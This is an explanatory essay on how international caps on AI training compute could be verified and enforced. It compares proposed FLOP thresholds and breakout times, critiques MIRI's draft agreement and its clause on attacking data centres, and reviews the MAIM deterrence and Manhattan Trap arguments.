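# Enforcing limits on AI training compute, and who gains from enforcement

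## What a compute cap is and what enforcing one requires

A compute cap is a rule against training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Its supporters want to halt or slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of them fear superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, which they think developers do not yet know how to control. No international cap is in force, but several groups have drafted one, and their proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Enforcing any cap requires detecting when a developer exceeds it and making the developer stop.

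### Training, chips and data centres

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers usually train the model first to predict text (pretraining), then to solve problems and behave as a useful assistant (post-training).

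The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its scale, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or group of chips. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so adding one to the exponent means ten times more FLOP. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years.

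Developers do that much arithmetic with AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, and an "H100-equivalent" is a quantity of chips with the computing power of one H100. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, a current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips sit in industrial-sized data centres. OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas will use about as much electricity as Seattle, and Epoch AI expects construction to take about two years and a few thousand workers. Satellites can photograph the rows of cooling equipment outside the buildings.

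This bulk is why people who want to limit AI start with the hardware. Chips are harder to pass around than a training method, which is an idea, or finished weights, which are a file that anyone holding it can copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on the fact that AI chips are expensive, specialised and needed by the thousands for frontier work. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Verification is also easier because only a handful of companies can make the chips.

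Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise inspectors to focus on finding chips rather than looking only for data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Ten buildings with 5,000 chips each can then do the work of one large one without any of them looking unusual.

### The proposed ceilings

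*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that sets two compute thresholds. States ban development above the upper threshold, and developers working between the two must show that they follow safety rules. Most later proposals keep this two-threshold structure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures for the cap: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The other four deal with verification and don't specify a figure.

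| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 |

*A Narrow Path* also limits computing speed, to 10^19 FLOP/s, and *Keep the Future Human* limits it to 10^20. The cluster that probably trained GPT-4 ran at about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, three-quarters of the lower limit. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene data center runs at 2 × 10^21, twenty times the higher limit. The MIRI draft sets a much lower threshold for monitoring, which it requires for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

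OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI data that Our World in Data reported in December. That is 6 per cent below the loosest caps and 940 times the strictest. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would have stopped no model with a published estimate, but about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest. A cap at 10^24 would have ruled out models well behind the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both free to download, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues.

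But the largest run is a poor guide to how much compute a capable model needs. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 机器之心. In a forum thread the next day, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, because unmonitored hardware might soon be enough for a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's stronger Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. If these outsider's estimates are roughly right,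 the ceilings at 10^27 are already too high to prevent a model of that class.

A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive over time. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so a developer who stays just under the cap can build a better model every year. To hold ability constant, the cap would have to drop by about two thirds annually. Miotti's treaty provides for a yearly review for this reason. The MIRI draft also restricts research into better algorithms, a measure it calls controversial and normally a bad idea but considers necessary here.

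A cap must also specify which computation counts. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* adds pretraining and fine-tuning together and does not adjust for the precision of the arithmetic. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now train largely with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reader could argue that such a run contains no FLOP at all. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean the final run, though a company may use more compute on the experiments that lead up to it. Some in the industry would rather limit pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. An inspector also cannot work out a model's loss by counting chips.

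### From detection to confirmation

Enforcement has five steps: detect the violation, attribute it to someone, decide on a response, act, and confirm that the activity has stopped. Most published work focuses on the early steps. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and don't specify a response.

To detect violations under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors must track new chips from the factory, find chips that already exist, and monitor the ones they know about. For known chips, they describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check the register, for instance by rerunning a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and then work out whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Open-source satellite methods for finding hidden chips become unreliable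 somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

An enforcer that finds a busy data centre must still work out who is responsible for the computing done there. Epoch AI says outsiders often cannot tell who is using the computers inside a finished building. The owner may rent them to a company from another country, which may be working for a third party, and a training run spread over several sites may cross several borders. An enforcer that misidentifies the user may punish the owner for a tenant's training run.

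The decision then falls to the body the agreement designates. Miotti's treaty refers suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The MIRI draft gives control to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Either body will probably have to decide on incomplete evidence while the suspect denies the violation.

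Acting to enforce a cap may mean anything from a phone call to an air strike. Under Miotti's treaty, every state would prepare an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it exceeds the cap, and would rehearse it regularly.

An enforcer also has to confirm that a stopped training run stays stopped. Shutting down a data center is weak evidence by itself, because the owner can copy the half-trained model and resume training elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten, following the MIRI draft, propose that inspectors keep checking that powered-off chips stay off. If the run has already produced a dangerous model, the enforcer also has to find every copy of the weights or control the chips that could run them.

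### The range of measures

The mildest measures require the consent of the inspected party. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and six allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. A government can also fine a company within its jurisdiction or withdraw its licence, but neither penalty works when a government is the violator. In that case, the MIRI draft begins with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, which discourage cheating without physically preventing it.

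A stronger measure is for exporting states to cut off supply by refusing to sell AI chips, the machines that make them, or remote access to chips. Such an embargo limits the growth of a country's computing power but leaves its existing clusters running.

Remote disabling would reach those clusters. A chip might stop when it receives a signal, or stop unless its licence is renewed periodically. Four of the eight proposals include some form of kill switch. Cutting the power is a blunter method that needs no special chips. If a country has gathered its chips into a few monitored buildings, someone can cut the power to each building from a single point, but this still requires a person with access to the site or a government willing to send one.

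Past this point the enforcer uses force. Police or soldiers can seize chips. Saboteurs can corrupt a training run through its software or damage the power supply and cooling, and aircraft or missiles can destroy the building. Scher and colleagues write in their main text of escalating to "other means" to disrupt or impede development, which their draft articles specify as sabotage, seizure and military attack.

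### Breakout time

How far up this range an enforcer has to go depends largely on breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to build the forbidden system after starting to break the rules. The enforcer has to detect the violation, identify who is responsible, decide on a response and act in less time than that, so sanctions that take two years to have an effect won't stop a project that needs two months.

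Simple arithmetic gives an idea of the times involved. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. On those assumptions, a cluster would reach each ceiling after the following time:

| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
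| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The best argument for a low ceiling is that it gives an enforcer time to act between a developer crossing it and finishing a dangerous system. Suppose the dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP to train. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass a ceiling of 10^24 in seven hours, faster than most governments could respond, but it would need another four weeks to reach 10^26. An enforcer who noticed the crossing would have those weeks to act. With a ceiling of 10^27, the same developer could finish the system without breaking any rule. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would actually take, and Scher and colleagues give this uncertainty as a reason for setting their threshold low.

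Breakout time also depends on what the violator starts with. The table assumes working clusters. A state that has chips but no building for them must add construction time, which was reportedly 122 days for xAI's first Colossus cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might need a decade or more in a world that had dismantled its AI chips and the industry behind them. They decided against proposing such dismantling. Their draft lets existing chips keep running so that people can still use today's AI, and they acknowledge the worry that this leaves breakout time too short. They are optimistic that strong verification and political will can make up for it, but that depends on governments that distrust each other making decisions quickly.

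### Who gains

A cap that works would still not weigh equally on everyone, and the question of who gains has two parts.

Few states have the power to enforce a cap by cutting off another country's chip supply or bombing a data centre abroad, and the strongest of them have little reason to fear the same treatment. If these states apply the cap to weak violators but ignore their own violations or those of their allies, enforcement will be selective and the cap will help them keep their lead. Whether that would happen depends on which measures enforcement requires and who controls them.

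The other part concerns the ability to hide, because a cap binds only the developers inspectors can see. A government or company that concealed its chips well could train past the cap while its rivals stayed under it, and it would gain more the more faithfully they complied. A lower cap would let more parties try this, because a forbidden run would take less computation and need a smaller site.

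## The MIRI draft agreement and its clause on attacking data centres

In March 2023, more than two years before MIRI published its draft agreement, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* magazine that governments should be ready to bomb data centres. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), responded to an open letter that had just asked developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky replied that six months would achieve very little. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe might take at least half as long. Engineers usually learn from their accidents, but he expected the first serious failure with a superhuman system to kill everyone.

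Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would shut down the big clusters, cap training compute, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every AI chip sold. Armies and governments would not be exempt, and China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. If intelligence services found a country outside the agreement building a cluster, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that the signatories should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

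### The objections of 2023

A reporter asked about Yudkowsky's article at a White House press briefing, and critics focused on the airstrike. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposal might cause.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom already worried about AI, disagreed about the strikes. One pointed out that they would hit countries that had never signed the treaty, which goes well beyond enforcing it. Others answered that a country openly making biological weapons could expect similar treatment whether or not it had joined the convention against them, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before bombs. Someone cited Israel's air strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria, which had not led to war. A commenter called Jason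 replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. On LessWrong, another forum, a commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* warned of "GPU imperialism", presumably meaning that strong states would decide who else may own powerful computers.

Much of the dispute was about how likely extinction is. One forum commenter accepted that the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance above 99 per cent, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 per cent. However, whether a strike is justified depends on how much risk comes from the data centre being attacked, which can't be read off an overall estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the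 expected loss is 5 per cent of them, so the strike is worth it only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. A single training run slightly above a low cap would almost certainly not cause extinction. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took four times the compute that MIRI's draft would allow and did not.

A defender of the strike could argue that an unpunished violation would encourage others until the cap collapsed. The purpose of the strike would then be to preserve the cap, so the danger of the individual training run would hardly matter. But the enforcer would be risking a war over a model it does not believe is dangerous, and would have to persuade its own public to accept that risk.

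### From the article to a draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued again for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its website carries a full legal text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI's technical governance team wrote after members of Congress and others asked for concrete proposals. Under an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. In the website's text, the clause on force, *Article XII*, relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and MIRI adds that self-defence against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive.

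The November 2025 draft by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta keeps that clause but changes who runs the system. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. When Scher and colleagues launched the new draft, they explained that they had moved away from a highly centralised authority and left the hard work of verification to the leading members, the United States, China and perhaps a few others. They also stopped calling the agreement a treaty, a change they described as mostly rhetorical.

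In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI's preferred comparison for the signatories is the wartime alliance of rivals who fought together against Hitler. The essay argues that some governments or companies may want superintelligence too badly for any threat to deter them, so the coalition would have to make it impossible to build. Yet in their notes on the use of force, Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". The two positions are compatible if the threat works by persuading a would-be builder that the project will fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. This requires the coalition to be able to stop any project, including one belonging to its own strongest members.

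### Limits on training

Besides banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the draft forbids further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that already existed when the agreement began. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained above the main limit, and developers had released many of them openly. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but governments can forbid large amounts of further training on it. The draft also avoids the loophole in Miotti's definition of a FLOP by counting either 16-bit equivalents or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

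Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission from the agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). The developer must give the CTB all the training code, supervised access to all the data, and an estimate of the compute. The run may use only techniques on a CTB whitelist. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the CTB can order a pause.

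This gives the two countries power over fairly modest projects. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size. A laboratory in Norway or Brazil would need permission from both the United States and China to train one model on its cluster for a fortnight.

### Declaring, moving and switching off chips

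Article V defines a covered chip cluster as any set of chips that exceeds the 16-H100 limit in computing power or memory, if the chips share a site, are linked by a fast connection or work on the same job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country must find all such clusters in its territory, move them into declared facilities and give the CTB a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A large data centre can stay where it is. Owners keep their chips, but a company with a small cluster may have to house them in someone else's building and use them remotely.

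The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in Scher and colleagues' appendix. They expect governments to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters of 16 to 100. If that estimate is right, many countries acting in good faith will be in breach on day 121, and their accusers will be able to choose which to pursue.

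A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the CTB certifies its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap, repair them and put them into a hidden cluster. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision or resell the parts without permission.

Inspectors then check what the declared chips are doing. They may use cameras, power and network measurements, reruns of declared work and, in time, controls built into the chips. If the CTB decides these methods cannot rule out forbidden training, the owner must switch the chips off. This rule could apply to a great many chips from the start. The drafters think owners could get around today's remote monitoring, so until the technology improves, chips would have to be monitored permanently on site or stay switched off.

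Gathering chips in known places also makes it easier to use force against them. Scher and colleagues write that consolidated chips are easier to watch, and easier to disable if a country persists in breaking the agreement. The CTB passes all its data to the United States and China, so their air forces would have an accurate list of targets.

### Challenge inspections

Any signatory can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site if it has credible information about dangerous AI activity. The Executive Council must approve the request by consensus, and the host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from another signatory may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council agrees by consensus to change the limit.

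A day is too short to remove 10,000 chips from a building, though it is long enough to stop a training run and send the weights elsewhere over a network. The annual limit could matter more in a large country. Inspecting 100 suspicious sites in China would take five years, and China could refuse to raise the limit. The host must also approve the inspectors. The CTB keeps lists of inspectors acceptable to each country, which should reduce delays.

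The MIRI draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes inspections harder to start. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The MIRI draft requires every member of its Council to agree before an inspection can happen.

### Article XI: accusations and findings

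A signatory that suspects another of cheating starts by asking for an explanation. The accused country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can take the matter to the Executive Council, which may order technical studies or a challenge inspection. If a violation is found, the Council can require closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, the draft's name for sabotage, seizure and attack.

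The deadlines are short for diplomacy but long compared with a training run. Scher and colleagues assume that developers train with 8-bit arithmetic and use half of each chip's capacity, so 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days. The five days allowed for an explanation and the one for access would take up half of that time before an inspector saw anything. The drafters hope the procedure is quick enough that countries will wait for its result before attacking. They also admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

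### Article XII: Protective Actions

Article XII applies when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is conducting, or is about to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence that breach the main articles. The target may be a signatory or an outsider. It need not be a data centre, because the relevant breaches include illegal chip production and forbidden research.

Evidence of an aim is normally hard to get, and especially so here because the draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Hardly any developer would admit to wanting that. Article II therefore requires everyone to presume that a developer is aiming for superintelligence if it trains without CTB authorisation and breaks the limits on training. An accuser has to prove only the unauthorised training, not the intent behind it. An unauthorised run of 2 × 10^24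 FLOP, half of what DeepSeek-R1 took, would be enough to establish the aim, although the attacker would still have to argue that force was necessary and proportionate.

The attacker also judges that for itself, at least at first. Article XII gives the right to act to "a State Party", meaning any single signatory. The Executive Council can recommend an attack, but the attacker does not need its permission or a prior finding of violation. According to MIRI, signatories have no duty to enforce the ban against non-signatories, but they must assist reasonable measures against them, or at least not obstruct those measures.

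Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. "Outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations", they come after steps such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The exception for urgent situations may cover most of the cases that matter, since sanctions are too slow to stop a developer who already has a large cluster.

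The permitted actions are cyber operations to sabotage AI development, interception or seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physical disablement of facilities that directly enable AI development, which could include chip factories. Attackers must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives commanders considerable discretion. Scher and colleagues considered requiring data centres to be away from cities but decided against it. They think a data centre could probably be shut down without much collateral damage, and many are already near cities.

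An attacking state must publish a statement when it begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the attack's protective purpose, name the activities and assets under attack, set the conditions for stopping and commit the state to stop when they are met. The state may not use the operation to take territory, change a regime, extract resources or pursue wider military aims. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, once someone has verified the surrender or destruction of the chips, or when it decides for itself that the threat is over. The CTB presumably handles certification, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could block a certificate that would oblige it to end its own attack.

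Signatories promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. A country whose data centre had been attacked would have to accept that the attack was measured or wait for the Council to decide that it was not. The promise does not bind countries outside the agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect their measures against the spread of AI hardware to be aimed mostly at those countries. The ban on reprisals would therefore not apply in many of the cases where a strike is most likely.

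A state that attacked a data centre would have limited support in international law. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Governments and lawyers disagree about how far the right covers an attack that is about to happen, and it would have to be extended further to cover an attack that an AI nobody has built yet might one day make. If the target had signed the agreement, the attacker could argue that it had consented by signing. That argument would fail against a non-signatory, because a treaty does not bind countries that have not accepted it. The Charter also overrides any other agreement that conflicts with it.

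The drafters cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack, the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after it had obstructed UN weapons inspectors. They write that these precedents show states are willing to take such measures, not that the measures will work against AI. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, which was also Jason's objection in 2023. Article XII contains no special rule for a nuclear-armed target, whereas Yudkowsky had at least addressed the problem by saying that some risk of nuclear war was acceptable.

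The Executive Council reviews an attack after it happens. If the Council finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use its Article XI powers against the attacker.

### Who holds power under the draft

Article III requires the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, to reach consensus on all "proactive" decisions, a word the drafters do not define, and a proposal without consensus fails. Members do not have to step aside when they are the accused. The rules have these results:

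| Decision | Who makes it | Could the US or China block it when accused? | Could another country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a challenge inspection | Executive Council | Yes | No |
| Find a violation | Executive Council | Yes | No |
| Recommend an attack | Executive Council | Yes | No |
| Carry out an attack | Any signatory alone | No | No |
| Condemn an attack afterwards | Executive Council | Yes, if it was the attacker | No |

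While the Council has only two members, a majority requires both votes, just as unanimity does, so it makes no difference whether a finding of violation counts as a "proactive" decision. Making the accused member step aside would not help much, because the United States and China would then each be the sole judge of the other.

Each of the two can also protect its friends. An inspection in Britain needs American agreement and one in Pakistan needs Chinese agreement, so the countries most exposed to inspection are those without a patron on the Council. Article XII would allow the United States to attack such a country without consulting China, and the later review could not condemn the attack unless the United States agreed. The country attacked would have the same formal right to attack a forbidden American data centre, but very few countries could do so and survive the consequences.

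Between the United States and China, the Council offers little beyond a place to talk. Each has to rely on its own spies and satellites and on the inspectors in the other's declared data centres. Both promise not to interfere with this surveillance, and signatories must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If one country found strong evidence of cheating and the other vetoed an inspection, the first could only impose sanctions, leave the agreement, or attack a nuclear power. The cap would therefore hold between them only while both wanted it to. Scher and colleagues would probably agree, since they say that the agreement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and that no version can work without both countries. The American and Soviet arms treaties similarly depended on mutual interest, though they did not also give the two sides authority over everyone else's weapons.

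The two countries control the rules as well as the cases. They appoint and can dismiss the CTB's director-general. An amendment takes effect for all signatories as soon as the Council agrees to it, and other countries may only make recommendations. The director-general can authorise "activities deemed safe", including training runs above 10^24 FLOP, subject to the Council's veto. With a cooperative director-general, the United States and China could allow themselves projects they forbid to others. Other signatories can attend Council discussions and see sensitive information only if the Council invites them, while the CTB may not withhold anything from the United States or China.

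The agreement would give a seat on the Council to China but not to Taiwan, whose leading chipmaker, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and open its factories to inspection. They don't explain why Taiwan would accept inspections from a body on which China has a veto.

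### Military sites

Yudkowsky's article allowed no exceptions for armed forces. The draft does not exempt them from the cap either, but Article VII lets the CTB set different checks for different sites, depending on how likely each site is to be doing AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site may have more automatic monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around their visits.

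Scher and colleagues defend this as necessary to reach agreement. Armies and intelligence agencies have large computers that do nothing related to AI, and they won't let rivals inspect them. The drafters concede that other countries may see the difference in treatment as unfair. In their notes on whistleblowers, they also write that it may not be feasible for states to gather intelligence on what their rivals do inside military facilities. Foreign inspectors and foreign spies could therefore both have the least access to the same places. Whistleblowers might help, but a government hiding a project would choose its staff for loyalty.

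The provision favours countries with large classified computing networks, again especially the United States and China, while small countries without such a network gain nothing from it.

### Joining and leaving

A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. In that year it has to send its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment somewhere the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. These rules are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it kept its weapons programme. But they rely on the departing country to give up its own hardware, and a government that has decided to race for superintelligence is unlikely to dismantle its data centres before it leaves.

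After Scher and colleagues launched the draft, one commenter asked what superpower would permanently sign away so much power, and recalled that the Soviet Union had refused international control of nuclear weapons after 1945. One of the drafters replied that they had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the draft's, but expected the wider situation to matter more. The drafter thought that if leaders already feared superintelligence, leaving would not look attractive, because a country outside the agreement would be short of chips and might face sabotage. Another participant, who had run several wargames of similar agreements, reported that the agreements often broke down.

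### The replies on authoritarian misuse

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse an agreement that centralises computers, monitors training and tracks researchers. Under the agreement, American and Chinese inspectors could interview scientists in other countries, and both governments could place auditors in organisations they consider high-risk. Scher and colleagues also suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

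The drafters' main reply is that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and between one and ten people to control it. If it obeyed them, those people could hold power that nobody could take away. A halt would give societies time to prepare for this. The drafters add that many of the necessary powers already exist, since the United States carries out extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. They propose to limit abuse through multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency.

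The comparison is fair if the choice is between this agreement and an unrestricted race. It is less useful for judging whether the agreement needs to concentrate so much authority in two governments, one of them a one-party state. "Multilateral control" means, at first, that Washington and Beijing must agree, which protects them from each other but doesn't protect a third country from the two acting together. Under the draft, someone who loses a business or a research career because of a CTB decision has no court to appeal to. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues said they planned to write more about authoritarianism under the agreement. By September 2026 the MIRI team's blog had many new posts, but none with a title on that subject.

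### Why the draft keeps the chips

Destroying all AI chips would have reduced the need for force, but the drafters wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI, and they trusted inspectors to monitor the hardware. Access to chips is also the main reward for joining, because only signatories may own or make them, and only under supervision. An agreement that abolished chips would have little to offer a reluctant government.

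Scher and colleagues mention some intermediate options. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or countries could put important AI facilities in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. The draft includes neither, because the drafters wanted to use only minimal methods of deterrence.

This choice affects how soon the coalition might turn to force. A government with working chips could expel the inspectors and exceed the cap the same day. Its rivals could then call the situation an emergency and skip the peaceful steps in Article XII. But they would know where the declared chips were, so they might be able to stop the chips by cutting the power or sabotaging the cooling, without bombing the building.

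## Deterrence by sabotage without a treaty

States can sabotage each other's data centres without a treaty, and some strategists think the threat alone could hold back AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data, at the time. They published the paper in March 2025, eight months before the MIRI draft, which would allow similar attacks as Protective Actions but under written limits. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become too dangerous, and there is no set FLOP limit.

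### Why a state would sabotage a rival

If a country close to superintelligence loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave other countries defenceless, such as a way to find every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that its rivals will sabotage the project rather than wait to see which happens. Every government can foresee this, so none should try to build superintelligence.

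They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs take over AI research completely. In their example, a developer builds an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the developer would do a decade's work in a year, and a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close.

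All this assumes that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in a commentary that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AI does threaten nuclear deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, lists reasons to doubt that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power: a government can keep its nuclear command systems off every network, and dozens of warheads might survive even a clever attack. But a government may still act on a mistaken fear.

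### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, replied that such a project could start the war it was supposed to make unnecessary. They take two assumptions from the people who want to race, that superintelligence would bring military dominance and that governments act rationally to survive, and work out what follows without claiming that the first is true.

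An AI project large enough to win the AI race would need chips, power stations, supply chains and many researchers, so China or Russia would probably notice it. If they believed it would neutralise their nuclear deterrent, they might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. They might do this without wanting a nuclear war, if they thought an attack by hackers or conventional missiles would stay limited.

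Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but they think it would be too large to hide. Or China might expect to win and so see no need to attack, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they can't.

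They then ask whether two governments in this position could both hold back. In their illustrative scores, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

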